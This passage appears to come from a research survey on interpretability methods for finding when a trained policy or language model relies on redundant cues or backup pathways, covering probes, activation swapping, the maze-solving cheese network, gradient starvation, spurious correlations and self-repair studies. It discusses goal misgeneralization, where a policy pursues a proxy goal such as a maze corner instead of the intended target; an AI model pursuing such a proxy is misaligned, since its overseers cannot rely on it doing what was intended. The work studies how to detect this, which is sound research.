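The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of cues. Two cues with three values each give the nine rows of the table, and ten such cues give 59,049. Even if each cue is only present or absent, ten cues have 1,024 combinations, or about a million rollouts at 1,000 per combination. Testing only pairs takes far fewer rollouts, but it can miss redundancy altogether. If three cues are each sufficient, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero while the third cue is present.

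Two short series of tests are enough for most simple cases. Removing each cue in turn identifies the cues the policy needs, and presenting each cue alone identifies those that are sufficient by themselves. For ten cues, this takes 20 settings, plus one with every cue present and one with none. Shapley values use all the combinations of cues, so analysts usually estimate them from a sample. Both series can still miss the same cues. Suppose a policy goes left if cues A and B both point left, or if cues C and D both do. Removing any one cue leaves a working pair, and no cue is sufficient alone, so both series show no effect for any of the four cues.

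## Checking which cues a trained network encodes and uses

An analyst with access to the network can look for the cues in its activations, the numbers each layer computes from an observation and passes to the next layer. A network encodes a cue if someone could work out the cue's value from those activations. It uses the cue if its action depends on that encoded value. A network can encode a cue without using it, so the two properties need separate tests.

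### Reading a cue out of the activations

The usual way to test whether a network encodes a cue is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from one layer's activations. In the T-maze, that property might be whether the pill is on the left. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing networks, high accuracy means the information is present. Low accuracy means either that it is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Neither result shows whether the network uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing and never read again.

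If the analyst trains the probe on ordinary training mazes, a network that encodes only the floor will seem to encode the pill too, because sand always goes with a pill on the left. The pill and the floor must therefore vary independently in the probe's mazes. Even then, a flexible enough probe could compute the pill's position from almost any copy of the image, so its success may reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), as summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), proposed a control for this. They gave every word a random label, fixed wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels.

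*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with hidden units that encode values its output does not use. The network adds three whole numbers i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, in that order, and the output copies the second unit. A probe can perfectly read i + j from the first unit and k from the third, but changing either unit has no effect on the answer.

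The gap also appears in larger networks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues (2021) deleted the information that a probe had found and measured the effect on behaviour. Because any deletion may do some damage, they also deleted an equal number of randomly chosen directions from the activations as a control. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily match the property's importance to the task.

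### Swapping activations between inputs

To test whether the network uses a cue, the analyst runs the network on a source input and records some of the activations. She then runs it on a second input, replaces the same activations with the recorded ones and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the output moves towards the output for the source input, those activations influence the output.

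Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran both tests on a vision transformer that they had trained to count up to ten black shapes. A vision transformer holds a vector, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus a summary token from which it computes the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total count from the tokens of individual shapes. Yet replacing a shape's token in a one-shape image with the same shape's token from a two-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens no longer affected the answer.

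Probes could read the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still writing the count into the summary token from the other tokens, which would overwrite the swapped value. If so, the swap fails in the middle layers because another route still supplies the answer, just as it does when one cue is removed from agent C.

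Swapping an activation can fail to reveal that a network uses a cue, as the four constructed policies show. Suppose that each has an internal channel for the pill and that both cues point left. The analyst replaces the pill channel's activation with one from a maze where the pill is on the right. The cues now conflict inside the network, so the probabilities of going left come from the conflict row of the earlier table: 0.5 for the saturating policy, 0.007 for pill-first and pill-only, and 0.993 for floor-first. The swap has no effect on the floor-first policy, but on plain tiles, where that policy does use the pill, the same swap would send it right with probability 0.993. A swap therefore shows whether the network uses a cue in one setting, and the analyst has to repeat it with the other cue absent.

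### The maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did the earliest detailed study of this kind on a trained policy in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network from Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralization. The network starts at the bottom left of a maze and moves towards a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, so heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner led to much the same place.

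When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the corner region and the routes to the two places diverged, at what they call the decision square. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The policy was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three was larger. Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy has more than one goal and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

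The regression's inputs are also partly redundant. Without the distance from cheese to corner, its accuracy falls to 75.9%, but removing either one of the other two distances lowers accuracy by less than one point. Both of these run from the decision square to the cheese and tend to grow together, so the regression can use one in place of the other, and the small drops do not show that both are unimportant. Mini and colleagues are confident that the number of steps matters partly because they compared two mazes that differed mainly in that number, and the policy was far less likely to go for the cheese in the maze with the longer path.

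They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. They picked out 11 channels by eye whose positive activations followed the cheese when it was moved. They did not train a probe, so the evidence that these channels encode the cheese's location is informal.

In a test across 200 mazes, replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the policy's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the replacement came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, the action changed in 11% of cases. The gap shows that the channels influence the action largely through the cheese's location, and the 11% suggests that they also carry other information. In the 60% of cases where moving the cheese's encoded location didn't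 change the action, the new location may have called for the same move, the policy may have been heading for the corner anyway, or other channels may still have carried the true location.

A second comparison gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Swapping the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The location therefore matters only for the selected channels, but by less than Mini and colleagues expected. Averaging over every square probably dilutes the effect, since the cheese's location makes no difference to the next move in many squares.

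They also steered the policy by hand. With the cheese removed, they set one activation in one channel, number 55, to a large positive value at a chosen spot, and the policy often went there. To measure success they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the spot. Averaged over target squares in 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. One channel therefore does nearly as well as all of them, as one would expect if the channels carry the same information. (Both figures include the probability that the unedited policy already gave to those paths.)

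Placing real cheese at the chosen spot worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other pathways for the cheese besides the 11 channels. That seems likely, but the hand-made edits only crudely copy what the network computes when cheese is present, which could also explain some of the shortfall.

Other edits used whole patterns of activation. The difference between the activations with and without cheese gives a "cheese vector". Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the policy much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the policy towards the corner, but subtracting it did not push the policy away. An effect in only one direction could come from redundancy, a ceiling effect, or a vector that does not match how the network represents the corner.

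These results show that many channels redundantly carry one cue, the cheese's location, and that the policy's goal depends on the maze. They do not show that a target and a proxy are each sufficient in the same maze. The network comes fairly close, since it tends to head for the top right when there is no cheese and often reaches the cheese when it is not in that corner. To establish that the network resembles agent C, someone would have to show that, in mazes like those used in training, where both goals call for the same moves, the policy still makes those moves when either the cheese pathways or the corner pathways are disabled.

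### Colour and shape in 108 agents

In Brown and Young's mazes, the two cues are the goal's colour and its shape. They combined three colours with four shapes to make 12 goals and trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which produced 96 more agents. They tested all 108 on every pair of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. This gave 276 test environments, with 100 episodes in each.

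The preferences were graded and fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to model how often the agent chose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would prefer in the remaining quarter with 89.73% accuracy. That figure excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 trained with a distracting object in the maze.

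Changing only the shape of the training object could reverse which cue dominated. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Most agents valued both features to some extent, and the two values roughly added up. Brown and Young measured how far predicted choices were from observed ones using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Guessing at random gave 0.368, scoring each object as a colour value plus a shape value gave 0.125, and giving every object a separate score gave 0.092. The sum therefore achieved about 88% of the separate scores' improvement over guessing, and some of the remaining gap may come from the separate scores' extra parameters.

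To explain these patterns, Brown and Young modelled each agent with a short list of hidden values w that training adjusts. A matrix S records how salient each feature is, and the agent's value for an object with features φ is φ · Sw. If training runs to completion on one goal, the values become

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ,

where w₀ holds the values before training and τ is a constant. Training thus raises the goal's total value to a target, 1/τ, and then stops. It makes the smallest change to w that reaches the target, which spreads the increase over all the goal's features.

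In the simplest case, the features are equally salient, the target is 1 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red and diamond each reach 0.5. The red cross then starts with a value of 0.5 because it is red, so red and cross share only the remaining 0.5. The agent ends with red at 0.75, diamond at 0.5 and cross at 0.25, which is half the value cross would have had without the first stage. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents: a repeated feature grows stronger, an old one persists, and existing values inhibit a new one.

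The fitted matrix S also accounts for the reversal between red crosses and red diamonds. If the initial values are zero, S assigns about 67% of a red cross's value to the shape, but only 44% of a red diamond's. Brown and Young fitted S to the same agents, so this is not an independent prediction.

None of this shows whether colour and shape have separate pathways, because Brown and Young tested only behaviour. Each test also offered two objects, so an agent's choice of a blue cross over a green ring shows a preference. A removal test would put the blue cross in the maze alone and check whether the agent still went to it as reliably as it went to red crosses. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they did not measure random variation between training runs.

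### Why training keeps one cue or several

In Brown and Young's model, a new feature gains little value when an old one already earns the reward. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had earlier described a similar effect in classifiers and named it "gradient starvation". It illustrated the effect with pictures of cats and dogs in which light intensity indicated the animal. The network learned the light intensity but not the whiskers or body shape, which were also in the pictures.

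When a classifier with two possible answers is trained with cross-entropy loss, the standard method, each example changes the network in proportion to 1 minus the probability the network already gives to the right answer. At the start that probability is 0.5. Once the network has learned the floor cue well enough to raise it to 0.993, each example changes the pathway for the pill about 75 times less than at the start. The change never falls to zero, so starvation slows learning of the pill cue but doesn't prevent it.

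*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal version. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features in the training data, and z₂* the trained network's response to the second. The first feature starves the second if dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, meaning that strengthening the first feature reduces the network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when the first feature is stronger and the training examples couple the two slightly. The proof applies to an approximation of very wide networks with two classes. In a small experiment, a network trained to classify points on a plane ignored the vertical axis when a narrow gap along the horizontal axis separated the classes. It used both axes when a slight shift closed the gap. With the gap open, longer training and several common techniques for preventing overfitting did not make the network use the vertical axis, but a penalty on large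 outputs did.

The theorem does not apply directly to policies, because they learn from reward rather than cross-entropy. Brown and Young's model suggests that the pressure is similar, because each update is scaled by σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), where σ(v) is the probability of reaching the goal. This factor shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes reliable.

Networks tend to learn simple features first, and in extreme cases they rely entirely on a simple feature and ignore a complex one that predicts the answer equally well. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this in a controlled setting using strings of bits. A "core" function of some bits determined the right answer, and a simpler "spurious" function of other bits agreed with it in a chosen share of the training examples. The network learned the core function more slowly when the spurious function was simpler. Higher agreement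 also slowed learning, but it made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which learning suddenly took much longer. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly.

The neurons had by then split into two groups, one for each function, and the spurious group remained after the network had learned the core function. Agent C would need a similar split between neurons for its two correlated cues. But in these experiments the cues sometimes disagreed, which kept up the pressure to learn the core function. That pressure is missing when the cues always agree, as in the T-maze.

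In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, so the two cues agreed perfectly. On test pictures that included mismatches, its accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. On pictures of the birds against plain grey, its accuracy for the worse type of bird was 94%, compared with 95.5% for a classifier trained on grey backgrounds. The classifier often followed the background when the two cues conflicted, but it could use the bird alone when the background was plain.

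This is the closest example in these studies to agent C, although it is a classifier and not a policy. Two gaps remain. The network may have learned to recognise birds earlier, when it trained on a large general collection of photographs. Showing that the background is also sufficient by itself would require testing the classifier on backgrounds without birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without that head start on images that joined two pictures, a handwritten 0 or 1 above and a harder picture below. When the digit always agreed with the right answer, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst mismatched group. If the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, a logistic regression on the networks' final activations could still use the harder feature to classify mismatched images accurately. If it was a car or a truck, this worked only when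 the digit and the answer disagreed in at least a small share of the training images. Where the regression succeeded, the networks had encoded the harder feature without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that blacking out the upper picture would not have been a clean test, because a black square looks more like a 1 than a 0.

Kirichenko and colleagues propose retraining only the last layer on a small set of images in which the cues vary independently. This amounts to training a probe and using its output as the network's answer. It works only if the earlier layers have learned the intended feature, and *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that they do when that feature predicts the answer with much less noise than the shortcut. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks sometimes suppress a harder feature. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that this happens but hold that, in many practical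 settings, networks still encode the feature.

In reinforcement learning, unlike in classification, the agent's own behaviour can make cues correlated, because it determines what the agent observes. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how an agent that has settled into one route can learn to rely on features that are informative only while it keeps to that route, such as a timer, its own posture or its previous actions. A policy could therefore acquire a proxy that was not in the environment when training began.

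Weaker correlations may have no effect on the policy. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), reinforcement learning taught language-model agents to call a search tool whenever a certain cue appeared in the prompt, even for mathematics questions that did not need it. The agents clearly learned this habit when at least 80% of the training examples with the cue were paired with the search tool, but it largely disappeared at 70% and below. The experiment shows a policy using the cue as a proxy, but not whether the intended reason for searching would have been enough to prompt a search without the cue.

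No published experiment seems to have shown that a target and a proxy are each sufficient for the same action in a trained policy, though such a result could easily exist under another name. Showing this would take five results from the same starting situation. The policy would have to take the action when either cue is removed, fail to take it when both are removed, and still take it when the experimenter disables the internal pathways for either cue. The two pathway results are the hardest to interpret, because disabling one pathway can change what the others do.

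## Searching for backup pathways inside a network

An analyst who disables one pathway in a policy needs to know whether another pathway responds. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict the next word of a text, because researchers have studied their internals in more detail than those of any policy. The basic tool is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input. The choice of replacement can itself affect the output, as with the plain tiles in the maze.

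### Noising, denoising and three kinds of gate

Researchers often use a clean input and a corrupted one, which differs in a detail that changes the right answer. They can then swap activations between the two runs. In noising, they put one component's corrupted activation into the clean run. If the output changes, it depended on that component in that setting. In denoising, they put one component's clean activation into the corrupted run. If the output moves towards the clean answer, that component was enough to restore it. Inside the network, noising is like removing one cue from a maze that has both, and denoising is like adding one cue to a bare maze.

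Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use logic gates to explain when the two methods disagree. The paper studies circuits, the components and connections in a network that carry out a particular task. In each gate, a component B receives input from two others, A₁ and A₂. B is active in an AND gate only if both inputs are present, and in an OR gate if either is present. In an ADDER gate, B is the sum of the two inputs. Chen and colleagues built all three gates in a tiny transformer, where A₁ and A₂ each output 1 when intact (1.5 for A₂ in the ADDER gate) and 0 when ablated. The table gives the value of B in each case and its change under each method.

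| Gate | Both intact | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Neither | Noising A₁ | Denoising A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Their first corollary, which follows from the last two columns, is that noising and denoising both recover every connection of the ADDER gates. Only noising does so for the AND gates, and only denoising does so for the OR gates.

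The search method affects how much of an OR gate noising misses. A greedy method called ACDC tests connections one at a time and leaves the unimportant ones spoiled. It spoils A₁, finds no change, leaves it spoiled, then spoils A₂ and finds a large change, so it keeps A₂. If it had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁. A faster method, EAP, uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others are intact, and it finds neither. Someone who searched agent C with ACDC would therefore report only the pathway ACDC tested last.

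The second corollary concerns two properties researchers want from a circuit. A faithful circuit reproduces the network's output when everything outside it is spoiled. A complete circuit contains all the important paths, so the network fails when the circuit is removed. The smallest circuit that is as faithful as possible has every connection of the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate, while the smallest that is as complete as possible has every connection of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. A circuit containing only agent C's floor pathway would therefore be perfectly faithful in the training maze, and an analyst who stopped there would not learn that C could also follow the pill.

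Chen and colleagues propose running both methods and comparing the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. They applied this to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on three simple tasks. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising does, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections, so the researchers had both methods keep the same number.

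The share of each gate type depended mainly on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP found far fewer OR connections, and so did EdgePruning, which learns a mask over all the connections and also found few AND connections. EAP and EdgePruning favour connections with large individual effects, which a member of a redundant pair rarely has. The shares therefore can't be used to estimate how much of GPT-2 small is redundant.

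A pathway's gate type can also change with its inputs. The saturating policy is an OR gate for strong cues but an ADDER gate when both cues have strength 0.5, because g is then their sum.

### What tests of single components miss

Mueller (2024) had already argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that methods that intervene on one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose two neurons each push a third, B, close to its maximum. B is only slightly higher with both active than with one, so ablating either one alone barely changes B, and neither seems to matter. Testing every combination of neurons would reveal their effect, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, as it does with cues.

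One of Mueller's examples resembles the problem of a target and a proxy. In it, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and a third predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors may always fire together and have the same effect on the third neuron, although they respond to different things. Mueller recommends using more varied data, in which the two detectors don't always fire together. He also recommends injecting a high activation into a component when it is inactive, as well as ablating it when it is active, which combines denoising with noising.

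Mueller distinguishes this situation, overdetermination, from preemption, where one component produces the effect and a backup takes over only if the first fails. He thinks preemption is easier to detect because an analyst can ablate the components already known to matter and look for new ones. He writes that simple ablation would find the main component and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup only partly replaces the main component. If it replaced the main component completely, ablating the main component would leave the output unchanged, and the analyst would miss both.

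Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few components is acceptable when the network has so many. He replies that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case a map of the network would consistently leave out the same kinds of feature. The second is that the problem arises only if causes are all-or-nothing, whereas a network's activations are continuous. He replies that the marginal effects of redundant components are still small, and that researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, which makes the final result all-or-nothing anyway.

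Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, which weakens the argument. Researchers had shown preemption and found that networks contain a lot of redundant information. But when several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, so each has a measurable effect by itself.

The OR gates in GPT-2 small are the closest thing to a demonstration since then. To check their classification, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the output. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this result is partly built in, because they had classified a connection as OR when noising did not pick it out. The independent evidence comes from denoising, where restoring that connection in a corrupted run changed the output. This makes simultaneous overdetermination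 in GPT-2 small plausible. Establishing it would take a more direct test, which would identify two specific components that are both active on the same ordinary input and show that each keeps the output at its normal level without the other.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The evidence for backups that respond to a loss is much stronger. It began with Wang and colleagues (2023), who studied how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the prediction to a group of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to the current position. Three of these heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and write that name to the output. When they disabled the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to do the same job.

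The same year, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported something similar in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the predicted word, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. This only partly compensated for the replacement. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for it to develop backups.

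McGrath and colleagues also found that some late layers normally lower the score of the most likely word. When the ablated layer no longer raised that score, these later layers lowered it less. Compensation can therefore come from a component that starts raising the score or from one that lowers it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) then studied the phenomenon, by then known as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls theirs the most systematic study of it. They attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales activations, so that removing one component changes the effect of all the others. They attributed another part to a small number of late neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when it is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Two papers from 2026 disagree about how far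 this account can be improved.

### Removing the main pathway first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for the components that become important only after a known set has gone. They begin with a proof that the intact network may not reveal them. In a simplified version of their example, the output is

q + (1 − q) · b,

where q is 1 while the main pathway works and 0 once somebody removes it, and b is the activation of the backup, normally 1. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient of the output with respect to b is 1 − q = 0, so methods based on gradients detect nothing either. An irrelevant component with the same activation would give the same results. Once q is 0 the output equals b, so ablating the backup takes it from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing. No score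 based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network can distinguish the two.

Their method therefore ablates every candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main set S. The score of a candidate u is

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u without S) − E(effect of ablating u with S in place).

Here E measures how much the network's scores for all possible next words change, with more weight on words to which the intact network assigns higher probability. Subtracting the second term removes any importance the candidate already had.

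If S contains one component, the difference between the two effects, before E turns them into sizes, is the interaction from the maze example, with the candidate and the main component in place of the cues. For a larger S, Gong and colleagues prove that the difference is the sum of all interactions between the candidate and members of S, including those among three or more components. Measuring this sum takes little compute. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, excluding the three name movers leaves 141 candidates, and the method needs 283 passes over the data besides the clean run.

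Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name task. They measured performance as the margin between the network's scores for "Mary" and "John", which was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28. Removing the name movers together with the eight known backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from the separate removals.

They also measured how much each group of heads wrote directly in favour of "Mary" over "John". The contribution of the three name movers fell from 2.52 to zero, while that of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77, which favoured "John", to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. On this measure, the known backups supplied only about half of the compensation, and the other heads supplied the rest.

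The score ranked the eight known backups above most other heads. Its AUC was 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best standard score from the intact network had an AUC of 0.665, and measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758. The top of the list was still rather mixed, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are known backups. Four of them were in the top eight, and six were in the top twenty.

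Wang and colleagues had found those backups by disabling the name movers, so the labels may favour a method that does the same. To check this, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set without removing anything, using five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact network. The score had an even higher AUC on this set, 0.983. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact network had an AUC of 0.444, worse than guessing.

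One of their controls suggests that removing the main pathway may not be necessary for drawing up a first list of backups. Heads whose activity rose and fell with that of the name movers in the intact network were likely to be backups, and ranking heads by this correlation gave an AUC of 0.93 on the original labels. The proof does not rule this out, because a correlation involves more than one component. But correlated activity does not establish that a head contributes to the repair, so Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding other heads at their normal outputs to keep them from responding. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57 for the eight known backups, 0.90 for the top eight heads on the conditional score, and 1.97 for the eight heads most correlated with the name movers. Eight random heads gave 0.27, with a spread of 0.37 between runs. However, removing the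 heads with the highest conditional scores resembled removing the known backups more closely than removing the most correlated heads did.

The method depends on knowing the main pathway. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal damaged the output about as much as removing the name movers did. When they used the 16 closest matches as S, the average AUC for the known backups was 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC from 0.941 to 0.74.

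The results were weaker beyond the name task. The score correlated positively with how much repair each head carried in eleven of twelve tests, which covered four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, the heads chosen using the score made a circuit more complete than random heads did. In five of those models, they also beat a stricter control, the next-strongest heads of the same type.

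### Compensation as a standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair differently. They propose that components that seem to step in after an ablation were already responding to the ablated component in the intact network. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the difference between the two verdicts.

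Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it by degrees. A dose λ of +1 leaves the core at its normal activation. At −1 it has the activation from the partner statement, so it signals the opposite verdict, and at 0 it sits halfway between and signals neither. They then measured how much a later unit, such as a single neuron, contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. Between −1 and +1 the contribution was close to a straight line:

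E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution that does not depend on the core and γ is the strength of the connection to it. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight. Take a unit with own = 1 and γ = −3, which are invented figures. With the core intact it contributes −2, so it works against the correct verdict. At dose 0 it contributes +1, and at dose −1 it contributes +4. Someone who had measured it only before and after an ablation would say that the network had recruited it to repair the damage, yet the connection never changed.

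Ahmad and colleagues used the networks' weights to choose candidate units that write words related to truth or falsity. The core could influence 81 of these, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which reinforce the core. These proportions apply only to units chosen this way. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at +½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of a unit's range. They note that another smooth curve might also have passed this test. The response levels off beyond −1, so the law holds only within the range that the statements produce.

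On the name task in GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

The account also explains why self-repair has looked so noisy. Suppose the core's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, an activation of 3 is dose +1 and an activation of 1 is dose −1, so setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, twice as far from neutral as a full reversal. For the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal it should have removed. If the two activations were 3 and 2.8, zero would be a dose of −29 for the true statement. Zeroing the core across a set of prompts therefore gives each prompt a different, uncontrolled dose.

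Normalisation seems to play a small part in compensation. Ahmad and colleagues attributed no more than 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed in GPT-2 small, the known backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effect.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that an ablation activates, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a fixed connection that an ablation reveals. These descriptions overlap more than their wording suggests. In the proof about dormant backups, ablating the backup lowers the output by 1 − q, which is linear in q. By Ahmad and colleagues' definition, that backup is a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −1, and it looks dormant because the two terms cancel when the main pathway is intact. The disagreement is about how real components behave when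 the main pathway is partly intact.

When both cues point left, the floor cue's contribution at a given pill strength is g with the floor cue minus g without it. Two of the constructed maze policies show the possible shapes of this contribution as the pill fades from full strength to nothing.

| Strength of the pill | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating policy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
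| Pill-first policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The saturating policy behaves as the dose account predicts. The pill-first policy has a true backup that is inactive until the pill disappears. A test that compares only the two ends gives identical results for both policies.

Gong and colleagues ran a version of this test, although they were not trying to settle the dispute. They weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much ablating a known backup then reduced the margin. The reductions were 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, an almost linear increase. The backups were already partly active in the intact network, where ablating one reduced the margin by 0.047. Both findings favour a proportional response.

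But these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and the lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted are also averages, over hundreds of pairs of statements. If each head switched on abruptly but at a different level on each prompt, the average would still rise smoothly. Repeating the measurement for single heads on single prompts, with smaller steps, would show whether the line is real or an effect of averaging.

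Another test would be to strengthen the main pathway beyond its normal level. Ahmad and colleagues used no doses above that level. A counterweight should oppose the stronger pathway more strongly, whereas an idle backup should stay idle. A further test would estimate a head's slope from small changes to the intact main pathway, then use it to predict how much the head's effect grows after the pathway is completely removed. If the prediction held for the heads that conditional co-ablation ranks highest, an analyst could find backups without disabling anything, by changing the main pathway slightly and recording which components respond in the opposite direction. If backups respond only when the main pathway is completely removed, small changes will miss them.

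The outcome would affect how someone tests for two sufficient pathways in a policy more than what they conclude. But under the dose account, the measured compensation can be misleadingly large. If a zero ablation reverses a signal instead of removing it, a later component can look like a powerful backup even though it would contribute little if the signal were absent.

### From language models to policies

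Not every ability has a backup that can take over. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit that leads a model to expect a living agent after "The victim was examined by the" and a lifeless cause after "The victim was blinded by the". In each of four models, they searched for the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two sentences when they put its clean activations into a run on the other sentence. That circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 and between 7% and 13% in the other three.

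Punzo and colleagues also removed these circuits and conclude that the models need them for the task. This is evidence against a complete backup outside the circuits, which should have preserved the behaviour. There could still be redundancy inside the circuits, which are large enough to contain several overlapping routes. The result also does not show how many components would become more important after the removal, because a partial backup could respond without preserving the behaviour.

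The methods transfer to policies without much trouble. Robot policies such as π0.5 contain transformers, so an analyst can ablate their attention heads. In a convolutional policy like the maze-solving network, the analyst can ablate channels instead. The difference between the policy's scores for turning left and turning right can replace the margin between "Mary" and "John". Since an action changes what the policy observes next, the analyst should first compare single decisions made from the same observation. If an ablation changes the first step, later differences may arise because the policy is in a different place in the maze, not because the component is missing.

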